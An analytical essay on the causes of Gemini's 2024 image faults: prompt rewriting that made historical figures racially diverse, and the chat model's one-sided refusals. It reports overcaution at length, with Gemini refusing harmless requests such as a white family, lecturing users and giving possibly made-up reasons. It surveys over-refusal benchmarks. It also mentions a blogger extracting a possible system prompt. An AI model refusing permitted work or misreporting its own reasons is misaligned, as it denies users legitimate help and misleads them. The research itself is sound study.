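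However, the language models in those systems turn the request into numbers that guide the image model, rather than writing a new prompt in words, and a general instruction to be fair can easily be lost in the conversion. Park and colleagues also tried having a language model rewrite the user's words, again with little effect on the skew. One rewrite changed "a doctor" to "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which adds variety to the settings but not to the doctor.

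The text that Grogan got from Gemini, if genuine, was much more forceful than the Factuality Tax instructions, because it called for explicit ethnicities and they asked only for a diverse group. A good image model is unlikely to ignore "a Black man" or "an Asian man", so Grogan's text would probably have had a larger effect than the paper's instructions did.

Gemini also displayed several separate pictures, which makes extreme results more likely than they seem. If the rewriting step assigned an ethnicity to each picture independently, with an equal chance for each of the seven groups that FairFace uses, the chance that four pictures contained no white person would be (6/7)⁴, or 54%. For all eight pictures in the best-known post, it would be 29%. An instruction to represent all groups equally could therefore quite easily have produced those pictures without any rule against white people.

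This also weakens The Daily Wire's argument that simple variety would have produced at least one white Viking or pope. But the calculation assumes that the language model was choosing from those seven groups, and it becomes less convincing the more pictures users collected without a white person in any of them.

Language models may also overshoot. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports that 73% of DALL·E's pictures of "a pilot" showed women, as did 65% of those of "an AI researcher", a field in which about 26% of people are women. The study attributes this to keywords that OpenAI's system added to the prompts, which seem to have pushed the share of women past an even split. If the same happens with race, a language model that has to add an ethnicity would write "white" even less often than one time in seven. That fits Gemini's pictures, but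 the study measured gender, and race may work differently.

Three unrelated image models, including the one behind Meta's Imagine, have now produced the same error about the Founding Fathers, and a one-line instruction is known to have caused it in DALL·E 3. OpenAI's own instructions to make choices grounded in reality had mostly avoided such results. The wording of an instruction therefore seems to matter a great deal, and Gemini's extreme results are compatible with a badly worded one.

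### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A rewriting model might have made the Founding Fathers diverse because it lacked information about who they were. It might also have had that information and followed a diversity instruction that didn't mention history. Wan and colleagues tested ways of adding historical knowledge to the prompt while keeping the diversity instruction. The table gives DALL·E 3's accuracy on which racial groups were present.

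| What the prompt included | With "from diverse racial groups" | With "irrespective of their skin color or races" |
|---|---|---|
| The diversity instruction only | 56.63% | 56.39% |
| Step-by-step reasoning by a language model | 64.81% | 62.92% |
| A language model's own summary of the facts | 66.09% | 60.89% |
| A summary of facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.55% | 69.46% |

The plain request had scored 64.90%. Telling a language model to "think step by step" recovered most of the lost accuracy, without giving it any facts or asking it to be accurate. Asking it to write down what it knew about the people in the role helped by a similar amount. So the model already had much of the necessary knowledge but did not use it when given the diversity instruction alone.

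Looking up the facts worked best, raising accuracy above that of the plain request. This result probably overstates the benefit, because the team wrote the answer key using the same search procedure and the same language model, GPT-4o. The method therefore had access to much the same material as the key. A fairer test would take the correct answers from historians.

Step-by-step reasoning did little to reduce gender errors. The team explains that even when the language model had worked out that only men took part in an event, the diversity instruction could override that knowledge and lead the model to plan how to change the fact.

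Image models have much less knowledge to draw on than language models. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used 19 US statistics, such as poverty rates and voter turnout. It asked language models which group had the highest or lowest figure, and asked image models to draw a person from that group. The image models chose the right gender 49% to 58% of the time and the right race 23% to 30% of the time, close to the 50% and 25% expected from guessing. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94% on gender and 44% on race. The test puts image models at a disadvantage because a portrait is an odd way to answer a question about statistics. The race of the Founding Fathers is far better known than most of these figures, so a language model that scored 44% on race here could still get it right.

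Image models also make demographic errors about the past when nobody asks them for diversity. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, used three image models to generate 30,000 pictures of people doing ordinary things, such as listening to music, in ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st. The mix of race and gender in the pictures often failed to match a language model's estimate of what was plausible for the period. Because the comparison relies on an estimate, these errors are less certain than an error such as a picture of a female pope. But they are a reason not to assume that an image model would have been accurate if Google had not changed the prompts.

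### Whether accuracy and variety conflict

The Factuality Tax experiment makes it look as though a developer has to give up some accuracy to get variety. Huang and colleagues prove that this is true for any single question with one right answer. They measure diversity from 0, when a model always chooses the same group, to 1, when it chooses all groups equally often. If there are k groups and the model is right a share a of the time, its diversity score can be no higher than:

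−[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

With four groups, a model that is always right scores 0 for diversity, one that is right 90% of the time scores at most 0.31, and only one that picks groups at random, with 25% accuracy, can score 1.

That limit does not apply across different requests. A system can draw every pope as a man and still draw teachers of every race and sex if it can tell the two kinds of request apart. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Overcorrection* with 60 image subjects. Twenty leave race and gender open, such as "farmer", 20 imply a gender, such as "pope", and 20 imply a race, such as "samurai".

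The team tried several ways of adding variety to Stable Diffusion 3.5, generating 100 pictures per subject. One method pushed the pictures towards a random gender and race whatever the subject, and it changed popes as readily as chief executives. For the other methods, the team first had the language model Llama 3 complete a sentence about which genders and ethnic backgrounds a person in that role could have, repeated this several times, and took the majority answer. Rewriting the prompt to match that answer gave the best scores for both accuracy and variety, ahead of the unaltered image model.

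This is the clearest evidence that a rewriting step doesn't have to cause historical errors. Meta released Llama 3 two months after Google's pause, so a language model of that period could judge such cases when asked. The set of subjects is small, though, and some of the answers are debatable, such as listing "olympic medal winner" among the subjects with a fixed race.

### Teaching a model when to treat groups differently

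General instructions to be fair can also make a language model give false answers to questions it otherwise answers correctly. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) treats Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis as one case of a wider problem. It defines difference awareness as the ability to treat groups differently when there is good reason to. In another of its examples, Gemini recommended the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China, an answer that involved no image model.

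Researchers wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions and used them to test ten language models. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Some questions are about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Others are about values, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

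One score measures how often the model picks the right group when a question calls for a distinction, so a model that treats everyone alike does badly on it. The other is the number of correct distinctions divided by the total of correct and needless ones, which is low for a model that makes distinctions everywhere.

The team then added common "debiasing" prompts, which tell a model to avoid bias or stereotypes. These nearly always lowered the first score. After being told to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was. The effect was smaller on factual questions than on questions of value, but a rewriting model would have made a similar error if it could correctly identify the Founding Fathers as white and still gave them other races.

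Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences had the opposite effect, raising the first score but lowering the second, because the models began to draw distinctions where none belonged. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single prompt is likely to enable a model to recognize when a difference matters. If so, Google could not have fixed a diversity instruction just by adding a general reminder to respect history, since the model would still have had to judge each request.

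A developer who relied on ordinary fairness tests could have judged a system fair even though it gave a medieval king a random ethnicity. The team reviewed 37 earlier tests for language models, and 32 of them rewarded models for ignoring group differences. Two of the models that came closest to perfect on popular tests of this kind rarely scored above 0.75 on the team's new tests.

More recent research suggests that models can do better if they first decide whether a question calls for different treatment, and only then answer it. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on ten models and four sets of questions. It gave the best result on Wang and colleagues' first score in 28 of the 40 combinations. The researchers argue that models already had the ability but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier.

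The study's figures leave room for doubt. Different treatment was correct for only half of the questions, but in the first step Llama 3 chose it at least 98.9% of the time on every set. For that model, the extra step mostly replaced one default with another, and the score that improved doesn't penalise needless distinctions. On two of the four sets, models did about as well when the researchers gave them the wrong answer to the first step as when they gave them the right one. The study also left out factual questions, so it is only indirect evidence about Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers.

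Writing a new instruction for each request seems more promising than using a fixed one. In the best version that Park and colleagues tried, the language model identified stereotypes a request might trigger, then wrote an instruction to counter them. This lowered the skew from 0.859 to 0.804 in one system and from 0.857 to 0.746 in the other. But the method preserves only the attributes the user states. "A female data engineer" stays female, while her age and ethnicity can vary. A request for a Founding Father would be no less likely to produce an error than under Grogan's text, unless the language model inferred race and sex from the title.

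*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that identifies the subject of a request and asks a language model for the real proportions of each demographic group, with sources and a level of confidence. It then writes prompts to match those proportions. For "a doctor", one answer was 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. For a Founding Father, the same question should return only white men, which would leave the rewriting step with no race or sex to vary.

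## Where the refusals came from

Google treated the refusals as a separate fault, caused by a model that had become too cautious. The evidence for the refusals also differs from the evidence for the pictures, because Gemini usually explained its refusals in writing.

### What Gemini refused and what it drew

The most telling refusals come from paired requests in which a user changed only the race. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes one such pair from X. When the user asked for a white family, Gemini replied that it was "unable to generate images that specify ethnicity or race" and that its guidelines ruled out content that could promote harmful stereotypes. When the user asked for a Black family, it drew a young man and woman meditating in a living room. Another user got images of a Black scientist and a Hispanic scientist but not a white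 one, even with the words "Caucasian" and "European".

Engadget and DIGIT report similar pairs involving couples. For Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence*, reporters put five requests to Gemini and three other chatbots, changing the race each time.

| Request | Gemini drew | Gemini refused | Part of the reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family (X user) | Black | White | "unable to generate images that specify ethnicity or race" |
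| A family (Fox reporters) | Black, Asian, Hispanic | White | A "policy against generating images that could be used for harmful purposes" |
| A glamour shot of a couple | Chinese, Jewish, South African | White | "perpetuating harmful stereotypes and biases" |
| A couple as king and queen | Black | White | "unable to generate images of people based on specific ethnicities or skin tones" |

Not everyone got the same results. The New York Sun's *‘It’s Missing the Mark Here’* confirmed that Gemini responded differently to requests for white and Black men. But The Daily Dot's *Why Google’s new AI Gemini accused of refusing to acknowledge the existence* (2024) reported that Gemini would draw neither a white person nor a Black person. Popular Science, which could not reproduce the results users described, noted that other journalists had also seen Gemini refuse both. The former Google engineer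 whose post started the controversy warned "Your mileage may vary!" and guessed that Google was running experiments all the time.

The Fox comparison is the hardest evidence to explain by chance. On all five requests, Gemini treated white people differently from the other three groups. If it had singled out one group at random each time, the chance of it picking white people all five times would have been about one in a thousand. The true odds are less extreme, because Fox had already seen some of these refusals when it made the comparison, and a chatbot's earlier answers can influence its later ones. Gemini probably did treat white people differently for at least some users that week, but it is unclear how many.

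### Which part of the system refused

At least four parts of a system like Gemini can stop a request, and each tends to leave a different trace.

| Part | What it checks | What the user would typically see |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | The request and the conversation so far | A written reason that fits the request, in different words each time |
| Input filter | Words in the request or in a rewritten prompt | The same short message or error each time, which a misspelling may avoid |
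| Image filter | The finished picture | An error after a delay, or a set with pictures missing |
| Output filter | The chat model's draft reply | A stock message, or a different draft |

Gemini's refusals to draw white people seem to have come from the chat model, since the four in the first table are all worded differently. By contrast, after Google switched the feature off, Gemini gave Popular Science what reads like a standard notice, with a promise to announce the feature's return in "release updates". Microsoft's Copilot also seems to have used a stock message in Fox Business' tests. It rejected a request for images celebrating white people's achievements as "too vague", but accepted the same wording for other groups.

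Some of Gemini's replies also objected to the user's request. In one, it wrote that it could show happy white people but wanted to "gently push back", according to The Daily Dot. The blogger Joanne Jacobs quotes its refusal to imitate Norman Rockwell, a painter of American domestic scenes, because his work often idealised American life and played down race, gender and social class. That refusal probably didn't come from a filter with a fixed list of messages, since such a list would be unlikely to include one about Rockwell.

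A language model therefore almost certainly wrote these replies, but it is less certain that the model decided to refuse. A filter could have blocked the request and left the chat model to explain. *An overview of the Gemini app*, by Manyika and Hsiao, describes Gemini drafting several replies, running a safety check on each and ranking those that pass. Such a check could also have removed a draft containing a white family and left the user with one that refused. However, the description dates from July 2024, and Gemini may have worked differently in February.

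The reasons Gemini gave do not help to identify the source of its refusals. It told Fox that it could not generate "images of people", yet it drew the other three families. Its explanations may have been made up, as may its descriptions of its own instructions.

Text-only requests are better evidence. When Fox Business asked for the achievements of white people, Gemini responded that focusing on one racial group could be problematic. It then listed people "who happen to be White", but half of them, including Nelson Mandela and Mahatma Gandhi, were not white. It described the achievements of Black, Hispanic and Asian people without any disclaimer. These answers involved no image model or image filter. The chat model evidently treated requests about white people differently in ordinary conversation, and this is also the simplest explanation for the refused request for a white family.

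A few refusals look more like the work of a filter. Brussels Signal (2024) reports that "strong white man" produced an error message while "strong black man" produced pictures. The misspelt request for a German "Solidier" got through, which also suggests that part of the system matched words, though a chat model can be too sensitive to particular words too. Gizmodo's *Google Tells Anti-Woke Babies That Gemini’s Black Vikings Missed The Mark* attributes the whole problem to "safety filters", but filters alone would not explain Gemini's written arguments.

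### What "over time" could mean

A model's weights do not change by themselves, so Raghavan's phrase "over time" must mean that Google either replaced the chat model with a newly trained version or changed the instructions, settings or filters around it.

The phrase would fit a series of new versions well. Manyika and Hsiao describe a cycle in which people evaluate Gemini's replies and their feedback is used to fine-tune the model further. If the evaluators mostly reported harmful replies, each round would have given the model more examples of refusing.

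On the Wednesday of that week, Gemini refused to make some images that it had made for The New York Sun a few days earlier. Its reply to the newspaper cited a recent policy update. That explanation may have been made up, but new instructions or filters would explain such a sudden change better than retraining would.

Raghavan may not have been referring to those last few days, though. The Daily Dot published several refusals on Wednesday morning, and Robertson reports that Google posted its statement that afternoon. So Gemini was too cautious before Google publicly promised a fix, although engineers may have started work earlier.

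Retraining the model would probably have changed it in many unrelated ways at once and made it more cautious in every product that used it, while an instruction written for the Gemini app would have affected only the app. Someone could have told which had happened by sending the same requests every day to both the app and the same chat model through Google's service for developers.

Researchers now use repeated tests of this kind. *BioTIER* (2026) tested models on 542 biology prompts in May 2026, then retested four of the models in July with the same prompts and grading to measure how much their refusals had changed. A similar record from February 2024 would show when Gemini became more cautious, and Google's internal release history would show what had changed.

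The range of Gemini's refusals is weak evidence that they came from retraining. *The Gemini Incident Continues* reports that Gemini refused to advise on a Bitcoin mining operation or to give the slogan of the Houthi movement in Yemen. An instruction about race would not have caused either refusal, but a general instruction to be careful might have. Experiments from 2023 show that such an instruction can have a large effect.

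### How a model learns to refuse too much

The examples used in safety fine-tuning rarely specify what makes each request harmful, so the model may learn to react to words the requests share. If "kill" appears mostly in requests about murder, the model may also refuse to explain how to kill weeds. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call this lexical overfitting in *XSTest*.

XSTest contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, and another places violence in a video game. The test also includes 200 harmful questions for comparison. The researchers read every answer themselves. The table shows how often each model refused outright.

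| Model | Harmless questions refused | Harmful questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

A few lines of instructions nearly tripled Llama 2's refusals of harmless questions without any change to its weights. They did little for safety, because Llama 2 fully complied with none of the harmful questions even without them. It refused eight of the 25 harmless questions about historical events with the instructions and only one without them. It would not discuss questions that mentioned Hitler, which resembles Gemini's refusals to draw German soldiers.

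A general instruction can also have uneven effects. With its safety prompt, Mistral 7B refused to justify discrimination against Romani and non-binary people but complied with very similar requests about disabled and trans people. Gemini's one-sided refusals therefore do not prove that anyone at Google wrote a one-sided rule.

Training can have an equally strong effect. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's earlier LLaMA model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the model much less harmful. With 2,000, about 9% of the training set, it gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of *XSTest*.

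The model's scores on general ability tests barely changed, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed the problem. This may be how Google released a model that was more cautious than it intended. The experiment also suggests how caution could build up "over time" if Google kept adding safety examples.

Neither experiment tested requests like the one for a white family, but lexical overfitting could explain that refusal. If most of the training examples containing "white people" were racist requests paired with refusals, while many of those about other groups were harmless requests with helpful answers, the model could have learned to treat the word "white" as a warning sign. This is a guess, because Google has not published the examples. Manyika and Hsiao come closest to acknowledging such an effect when they write that Gemini may mistakenly refuse a question about one side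 of an issue while answering the same question about the other.

### Over-refusal in image systems and newer models

An image system can refuse harmless requests because of its filters, its chat model or both. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, tested five systems on up to 1,800 harmless prompts that looked harmful, covering nine subjects such as violence, privacy and discrimination. The average refusal rates were:

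| System | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% |
| DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's developer service | 18.5% |
| Google's Imagen 3 | 29.1% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, from Black Forest Labs | 35.9% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% |

These rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because the team kept only prompts that another model had tended to refuse. The two versions of DALL·E 3 are still worth comparing because both used the same image model. The version in ChatGPT refused nearly three times as often, so the system around an image model can affect refusals more than the model itself does. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter filters in ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's own tendency to refuse may also have contributed.

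FLUX, which filtered finished pictures, refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3% of those about public organisations' information. There is no obvious reason why such a filter would block a picture of a white family and allow one of a Black family.

Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts too. The correlation between safety and these refusals was 0.898, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly. But ChatGPT and FLUX both refused more of the harmless prompts about illegal activities than of the harmful versions, so some of their refusals were errors.

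Over-refusal was still common in 2026, although the latest tests cover dangerous knowledge and risky actions rather than race. *RefusalBench*, published in May 2026, found that three leading models refused more than half of a set of legitimate biology research requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate requests but only 51.9% of borderline ones, so its refusal rate did not simply rise with risk.

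*SteerBench-Work* (August 2026) tested whether AI agents correctly went ahead with an action or held back. The agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Developers may accept some of this caution for the sake of safety, but that reason does not apply to refusing a picture of a white family.

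### Whether one cause could explain both faults

Prompt rewriting could have caused some of the refusals if a filter checked the rewritten text, as it would in the system Solana described. A request for a 1943 German soldier might have been rewritten to describe a Black soldier in Nazi uniform, which the filter could have blocked as offensive. This could also explain refusals of requests for Vikings and nineteenth-century presidents that did not mention race.

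Cheng and colleagues showed that rewriting prompts can reduce refusals. When they had a language model reword harmless prompts about illegal activities to look less alarming, Imagen 3's refusal rate fell from 48% to 2%, but only 44% of the new prompts kept the original meaning. Adding sensitive words to prompts could presumably increase refusals.

This does not explain the refusal to show a white family. The user had already specified the race, so Grogan's text, which adds only missing details, would not have changed the prompt. A filter that blocked every mention of ethnicity would also have blocked the request for a Black family and, if Google was rewriting prompts to add ethnicities, the request for the Founding Fathers.

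A filter that reacted only to "white" could explain both the refusals and the missing white people. If the rewriting step had described some of the popes and Vikings as white and the filter had removed those descriptions, users would have seen only the others. This explanation is less likely because Robertson's colleague received what looked like a white German soldier, and The Daily Dot got a white man among four pictures for "an American", although Imagen 2 could have drawn a white man from a description that did not mention race. Such a filter also would not explain the answers about white people's achievements.

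Conflicting instructions may also have caused the refusals. A chat model that was told to represent all groups equally, and had also learned not to single out any race, might refuse to draw a family of one race. That would explain why Gemini refused to draw either a white person or a Black person for The Daily Dot. It would not explain why other users could get a Black family but not a white one.

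The best candidate for a single cause is a chat model trained or instructed to avoid showing only white people. It would add variety when the user didn't specify race and resist requests for white people. Nellie Bowles of The Free Press, whom Jacobs quotes, saw both in one reply when she requested a European family and Gemini offered "a variety of images featuring diverse families" instead. The list of white achievers that included Mandela and Gandhi showed the same two faults in text.

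If this chat model also wrote the prompts for Imagen 2, its bias could explain both the inaccurate images of the Founding Fathers and the refusal to draw a white family. If Google used a separate rewriting model, as Solana reported, the two faults had different immediate causes, though the same policy may have shaped both models. Neither setup would explain the refusals about Tiananmen Square and Bitcoin mining, which fit the general caution that Raghavan described. The refusal to draw a white family probably had more in common with the unwanted diversity in the images than with these other refusals.

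## What the repair and later image systems show about the cause

Google described the repair almost as vaguely as it had described the fault, so its account does not clearly show what had been broken. The remaining evidence comes from how long the repair took, how Google tested its next image model and how its later systems work.

### The return of pictures of people

Demis Hassabis said at the Barcelona trade show on 26 February 2024 that Google hoped to restore the feature "in the next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). A Google spokesperson confirmed that it was still off in mid-May, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google still hasn’t fixed Gemini’s biased image generator* (2024). Google announced its return on 28 August, as Axios reported that day in *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and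 resumes generating people* (2024). The announcement came 188 days after the pause.

Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people for paying customers first. In *New in Gemini*, it promised an early version, starting in English, to Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise users. Imagen 3 had replaced Imagen 2 as the image generator. Google still did not allow pictures of children or photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

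In October 2024, PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* reported that free users could use Imagen 3, but needed a $19.99-a-month subscription to generate images of people. Li, in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, later found the feature working on some free accounts. The technology writer Ryan dates that release to February 2025, so free users had waited about a year.

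Google said it had made "technical improvements to the product", improved its evaluation sets, carried out red-teaming exercises and adopted "clear product principles". Most of these steps concerned testing and policy, which fits Sergey Brin's admission that the testing had not been thorough. The "technical improvements" could have been almost anything. Google also replaced the image model at the same time, so the feature's return can't show whether Imagen 2 had been at fault.

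### Whether six months is too long for one bad instruction

The six-month delay is consistent with a fault in a written instruction, which an engineer can edit in minutes, as well as with a deeper problem such as a badly trained model. Raghavan had promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back, and Google had to build some of the tests. Google also had a new image model, Imagen 3, on the way, and may have preferred to repair the feature once, for that model, rather than twice.

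Free users waited more than five months for something that paying customers could already use, which suggests that caution explains much of the delay. Google may have been fixing smaller problems in that time, but it evidently had a version it was willing to sell.

Hassabis's forecast is better evidence of the cause than the delay. Four days after the pause, when Google's engineers had presumably found the main fault, he expected a repair within weeks. That forecast fits a bad instruction or a faulty rewriting model better than a plan to retrain Imagen 2. It is still weak evidence, because executives often underestimate how long repairs take and Google could have gone back to an older version of Imagen 2 just as quickly.

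Bloomberg's *DeepMind chief says Google's bungled AI faces feature is returning soon* (2024) also reports that DeepMind's chief blamed the difficulty of launching a "multi-modal" system, one that handles both text and images. The remark is too general to be strong evidence, but it might mean that the fault lay in how the chat model and Imagen 2 worked together.

Creative Collaboration blamed "clumsy hardcoding", meaning a fixed rule, without citing evidence. In its examples, Gemini drew a Roman legion as racially diverse soldiers but drew Zulu warriors as Black. A rule that filled in only missing ethnicities, like the one in Conor Grogan's text, would have produced this difference, because "Zulu" names an ethnic group and "Roman legion" does not. A fine-tuned image model could have done the same if it had learned to follow ethnic names in prompts.

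The "clear product principles" may be the ones in Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app*. That page is undated, but it describes Gems as coming soon, so it was probably written before Google released Gems and announced the return of images of people on the same day. One principle is that Gemini should neither assume what a user intends nor judge the user's opinions. Grogan's text contained the assumption that a user who hadn't named an ethnicity had forgotten to, and Gemini's lectures to people who asked for a white family were judgmental.

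On the same page, Google also sets a goal of fewer refusals and describes its sample answers as showing "how we're training Gemini to respond". Google therefore seems to have seen training as a way to correct at least some of the chat model's behaviour, which supports the view that the excess caution was partly in that model's weights. The page says little about the cause of the Founding Fathers images, since none of the sample requests is for a picture.

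### What Google tested in Imagen 3

Google's technical report on Imagen 3 describes a check that could have caught errors like Gemini's. Throughout the model's development, red teamers, both specialist staff and recruited participants, tried to provoke failures that included "historical inaccuracies or harmful stereotypes".

A team separate from the developers ran the other check. It looked for pictures that did not match the race or sex in the request, whether the user had stated these or implied them by naming a historically or culturally defined group, such as the Founding Fathers. The team found that Imagen 3 "matched user expected behavior".

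Google doesn't say how many pictures the team examined in either check, how often the model failed or which groups the team tried. Nor does it report the same check on Imagen 2, although it compared the two models on professions. If Imagen 2 had drawn the Founding Fathers correctly without the Gemini app, the app would have been the likely cause of the errors.

These checks also tested the image model rather than the whole of Gemini. If a rewriting step sends the model the words "an Asian man in colonial dress" and the model draws one, it has matched the request it received. Google writes that it runs further evaluations on each product that uses the model. Those evaluations would have exposed a bad diversity instruction, but the report doesn't include their results.

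Google still aimed for Imagen 3 to produce varied pictures "within the requirements of a user prompt", and its images showed somewhat more varied people than Imagen 2's. Some of the work of varying people may therefore have moved from the app into the image model. Researchers generated images of varied hospital executives in Gemini that October, a hint that the app may still have done some of that work.

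### A rewriter with an off switch

A year after the row, Google gave software developers a prompt rewriter they could inspect. A Japanese developer's post of 5 February 2025, *Googleの画像生成AI「Imagen3」のプロンプト強化の効果とは?*, described it as a new feature of Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, that worked with only one version of Imagen 3. Google's *Gemini deprecations* gives 6 February as the release date of that version in a related service. Google later extended the rewriter to three versions of Imagen 4.

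Google Cloud says the rewriter adds detail to prompts to produce better pictures, and warns that quality may suffer without it. It is on by default, but developers can turn it off by setting `enhancePrompt` to false. A request can return up to four pictures. If the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, each picture comes with the rewritten prompt that produced it.

It is less clear whether the rewriter changes longer prompts. The Japanese developer understood that it did not, but Google's documentation states only that the service does not return the rewritten text. This matters for the study in which Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people, because all of the study's prompts were longer than 30 words. If the developer was right, Imagen 4 Fast received those prompts as written and the skew came from the model itself.

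A researcher could use this switch to separate the effect of rewriting from that of the image model. The test would use three types of short request: those that leave race and sex open ("a teacher"), those that imply them ("a Founding Father of America") and those that state them ("a white family"). The researcher would send each request to the same image model in four ways.

| Text sent | Rewriter | What the pictures would show |
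|---|---|---|
| The short request | Off | What the image model draws on its own |
| The short request | On | The combined effect of the rewriter and the image model |
| The rewritten text, without any race or sex that the rewriter added | Off | The effect of the other added details, such as clothes and setting |
| The short request plus only the added race or sex | Off | The effect of those words alone |

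People would then judge each picture without knowing which method had produced it. If the Founding Fathers were racially diverse only when the rewriter was on, and the returned texts named races the user hadn't asked for, rewriting would be the cause. If they were just as diverse with the rewriter off, the cause would be in the image model.

The experiment would need few pictures if the rewriter had a large effect. If it raised the share of non-white Founding Fathers from 5% to 25%, about 60 pictures with the rewriter on and 60 with it off would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% equally often would take nearly 500 with each setting.

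*Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) compared images from original and rewritten prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5, generating four pictures per prompt. With the original prompts, eight sets had no women and four had no men. When language models rewrote the prompts, the number of sets missing one sex fell to zero with Claude, one with ChatGPT, two with Mistral and seven with Llama.

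The study attributes the better results to rewrites that described people's visible features. Other rewrites, especially Llama's, often just inserted the word "diverse". Grogan's text was of the more effective kind because it called for explicit genders and ethnicities.

Nobody outside Google could have run the experiment on the Gemini of February 2024. The rewriter never covered Imagen 2, and the app had no switch for rewriting and did not return the text that reached the image model. Developers could have sent requests directly to Imagen 2 while Google Cloud still offered it, but that would have tested only the first row of the table. Google never made that month's chat model, its instructions or any rewriting model available separately.

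Developers can probably no longer run even the later version of the experiment. According to Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*, Google planned to shut down every Imagen model across its services as early as 17 August 2026. Developers therefore had about 18 months to try it. Google could still run the original experiment if it has kept copies of the models and instructions.

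### Pictures made inside the language model

Google replaced Imagen with a line of models nicknamed Nano Banana, which began with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in August 2025. Google (2026) released the latest, Nano Banana 2.1, on 6 October 2026 and calls one of its predecessors a "built-in multimodal model". OpenAI has made a similar change with GPT Image. A model of this kind processes words and pictures together and can use the whole conversation when it makes an image, instead of writing a description for a separate program such as Imagen 2.

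When the language model and the image model are largely the same model, fine-tuning the language model also changes the image model. This makes it harder to distinguish the effects of tuning from those of prompt rewriting. A diversity instruction can also affect the picture without producing a rewritten prompt that an outsider could read. Park and colleagues had a language model write instructions for each request, which worked in a similar way. These instructions made the people more varied without making the pictures worse or less faithful to the prompt.

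The change could also make historical errors less likely, provided the language models use their historical knowledge, which is greater than that of image models like Imagen 2. DALL·E 3 became more accurate when a language model reasoned step by step before writing the prompt. The newer Nano Banana models have a "thinking level" setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Firebase recommends the minimal level to replace the fast version of Imagen 4 and the high level to replace the standard version. Asking for the same historical groups at both levels would test whether reasoning prevents errors in these models too.

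*Did Gemini 2.5 accidentally leak its prompt to me?* (2025) reproduces what may be the system prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The text is unconfirmed, but it suggests that the Gemini app kept some division of labour. The blogger obtained it by asking the model for its "base prompt" the day after the public release, and wondered whether it was a hallucination.

According to this text, the chat model only inserts a tag where a picture should go, and "a separate image generation and editing model" replaces the tag with a picture. The chat model does not need to describe the picture, because the image model has access to the entire conversation. The text contains no diversity instruction, and it forbids the chat model from making any "ethical, moral, or safety judgment" about what the user wants to see, on the principle that "Depiction is not Endorsement".

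If the text is genuine, Google had stopped using the chat model to rewrite requests and decide which ones to refuse, the two jobs in which it may have failed in 2024. That would suggest, but not prove, that Google thought the chat model had been part of the problem, since Google could have simplified the design for speed. The image model may also have had its own instructions that the blogger did not see.

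### What the newer systems draw

Tests of later models have mostly found too little variety. Balestrio found that both OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image overwhelmingly drew white people with light skin when prompts left race and sex open. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning made little difference. The two models differed sharply in which sex they tended to draw. In July 2025, Friedrich and colleagues had already named Google's Imagen among the newer commercial models that still lacked variety.

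This is the opposite of what Gemini's users complained about in 2024. The simplest explanation is that image models tend to show white people unless something counteracts that tendency, and that in February 2024 something in Gemini counteracted it very strongly. However, Balestrio tested the Google model through the cloud service, and the app may add variety of its own.

Historical accuracy in the newest systems is harder to judge, because Balestrio's prompts had no historical setting, and De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tested three diffusion models rather than systems like Nano Banana. Their method would be easy to apply to the newer systems, and it checks for modern objects in old scenes as well as for implausible people. If a model got the clothes and objects right but the people wrong, as Gemini did in 2024, the cause would probably be a diversity policy, whereas errors in all three might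 only reflect limited historical knowledge.

### The claim that Google trained the model to do it

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319* (July 2025), "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", says a major AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because it was "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion).

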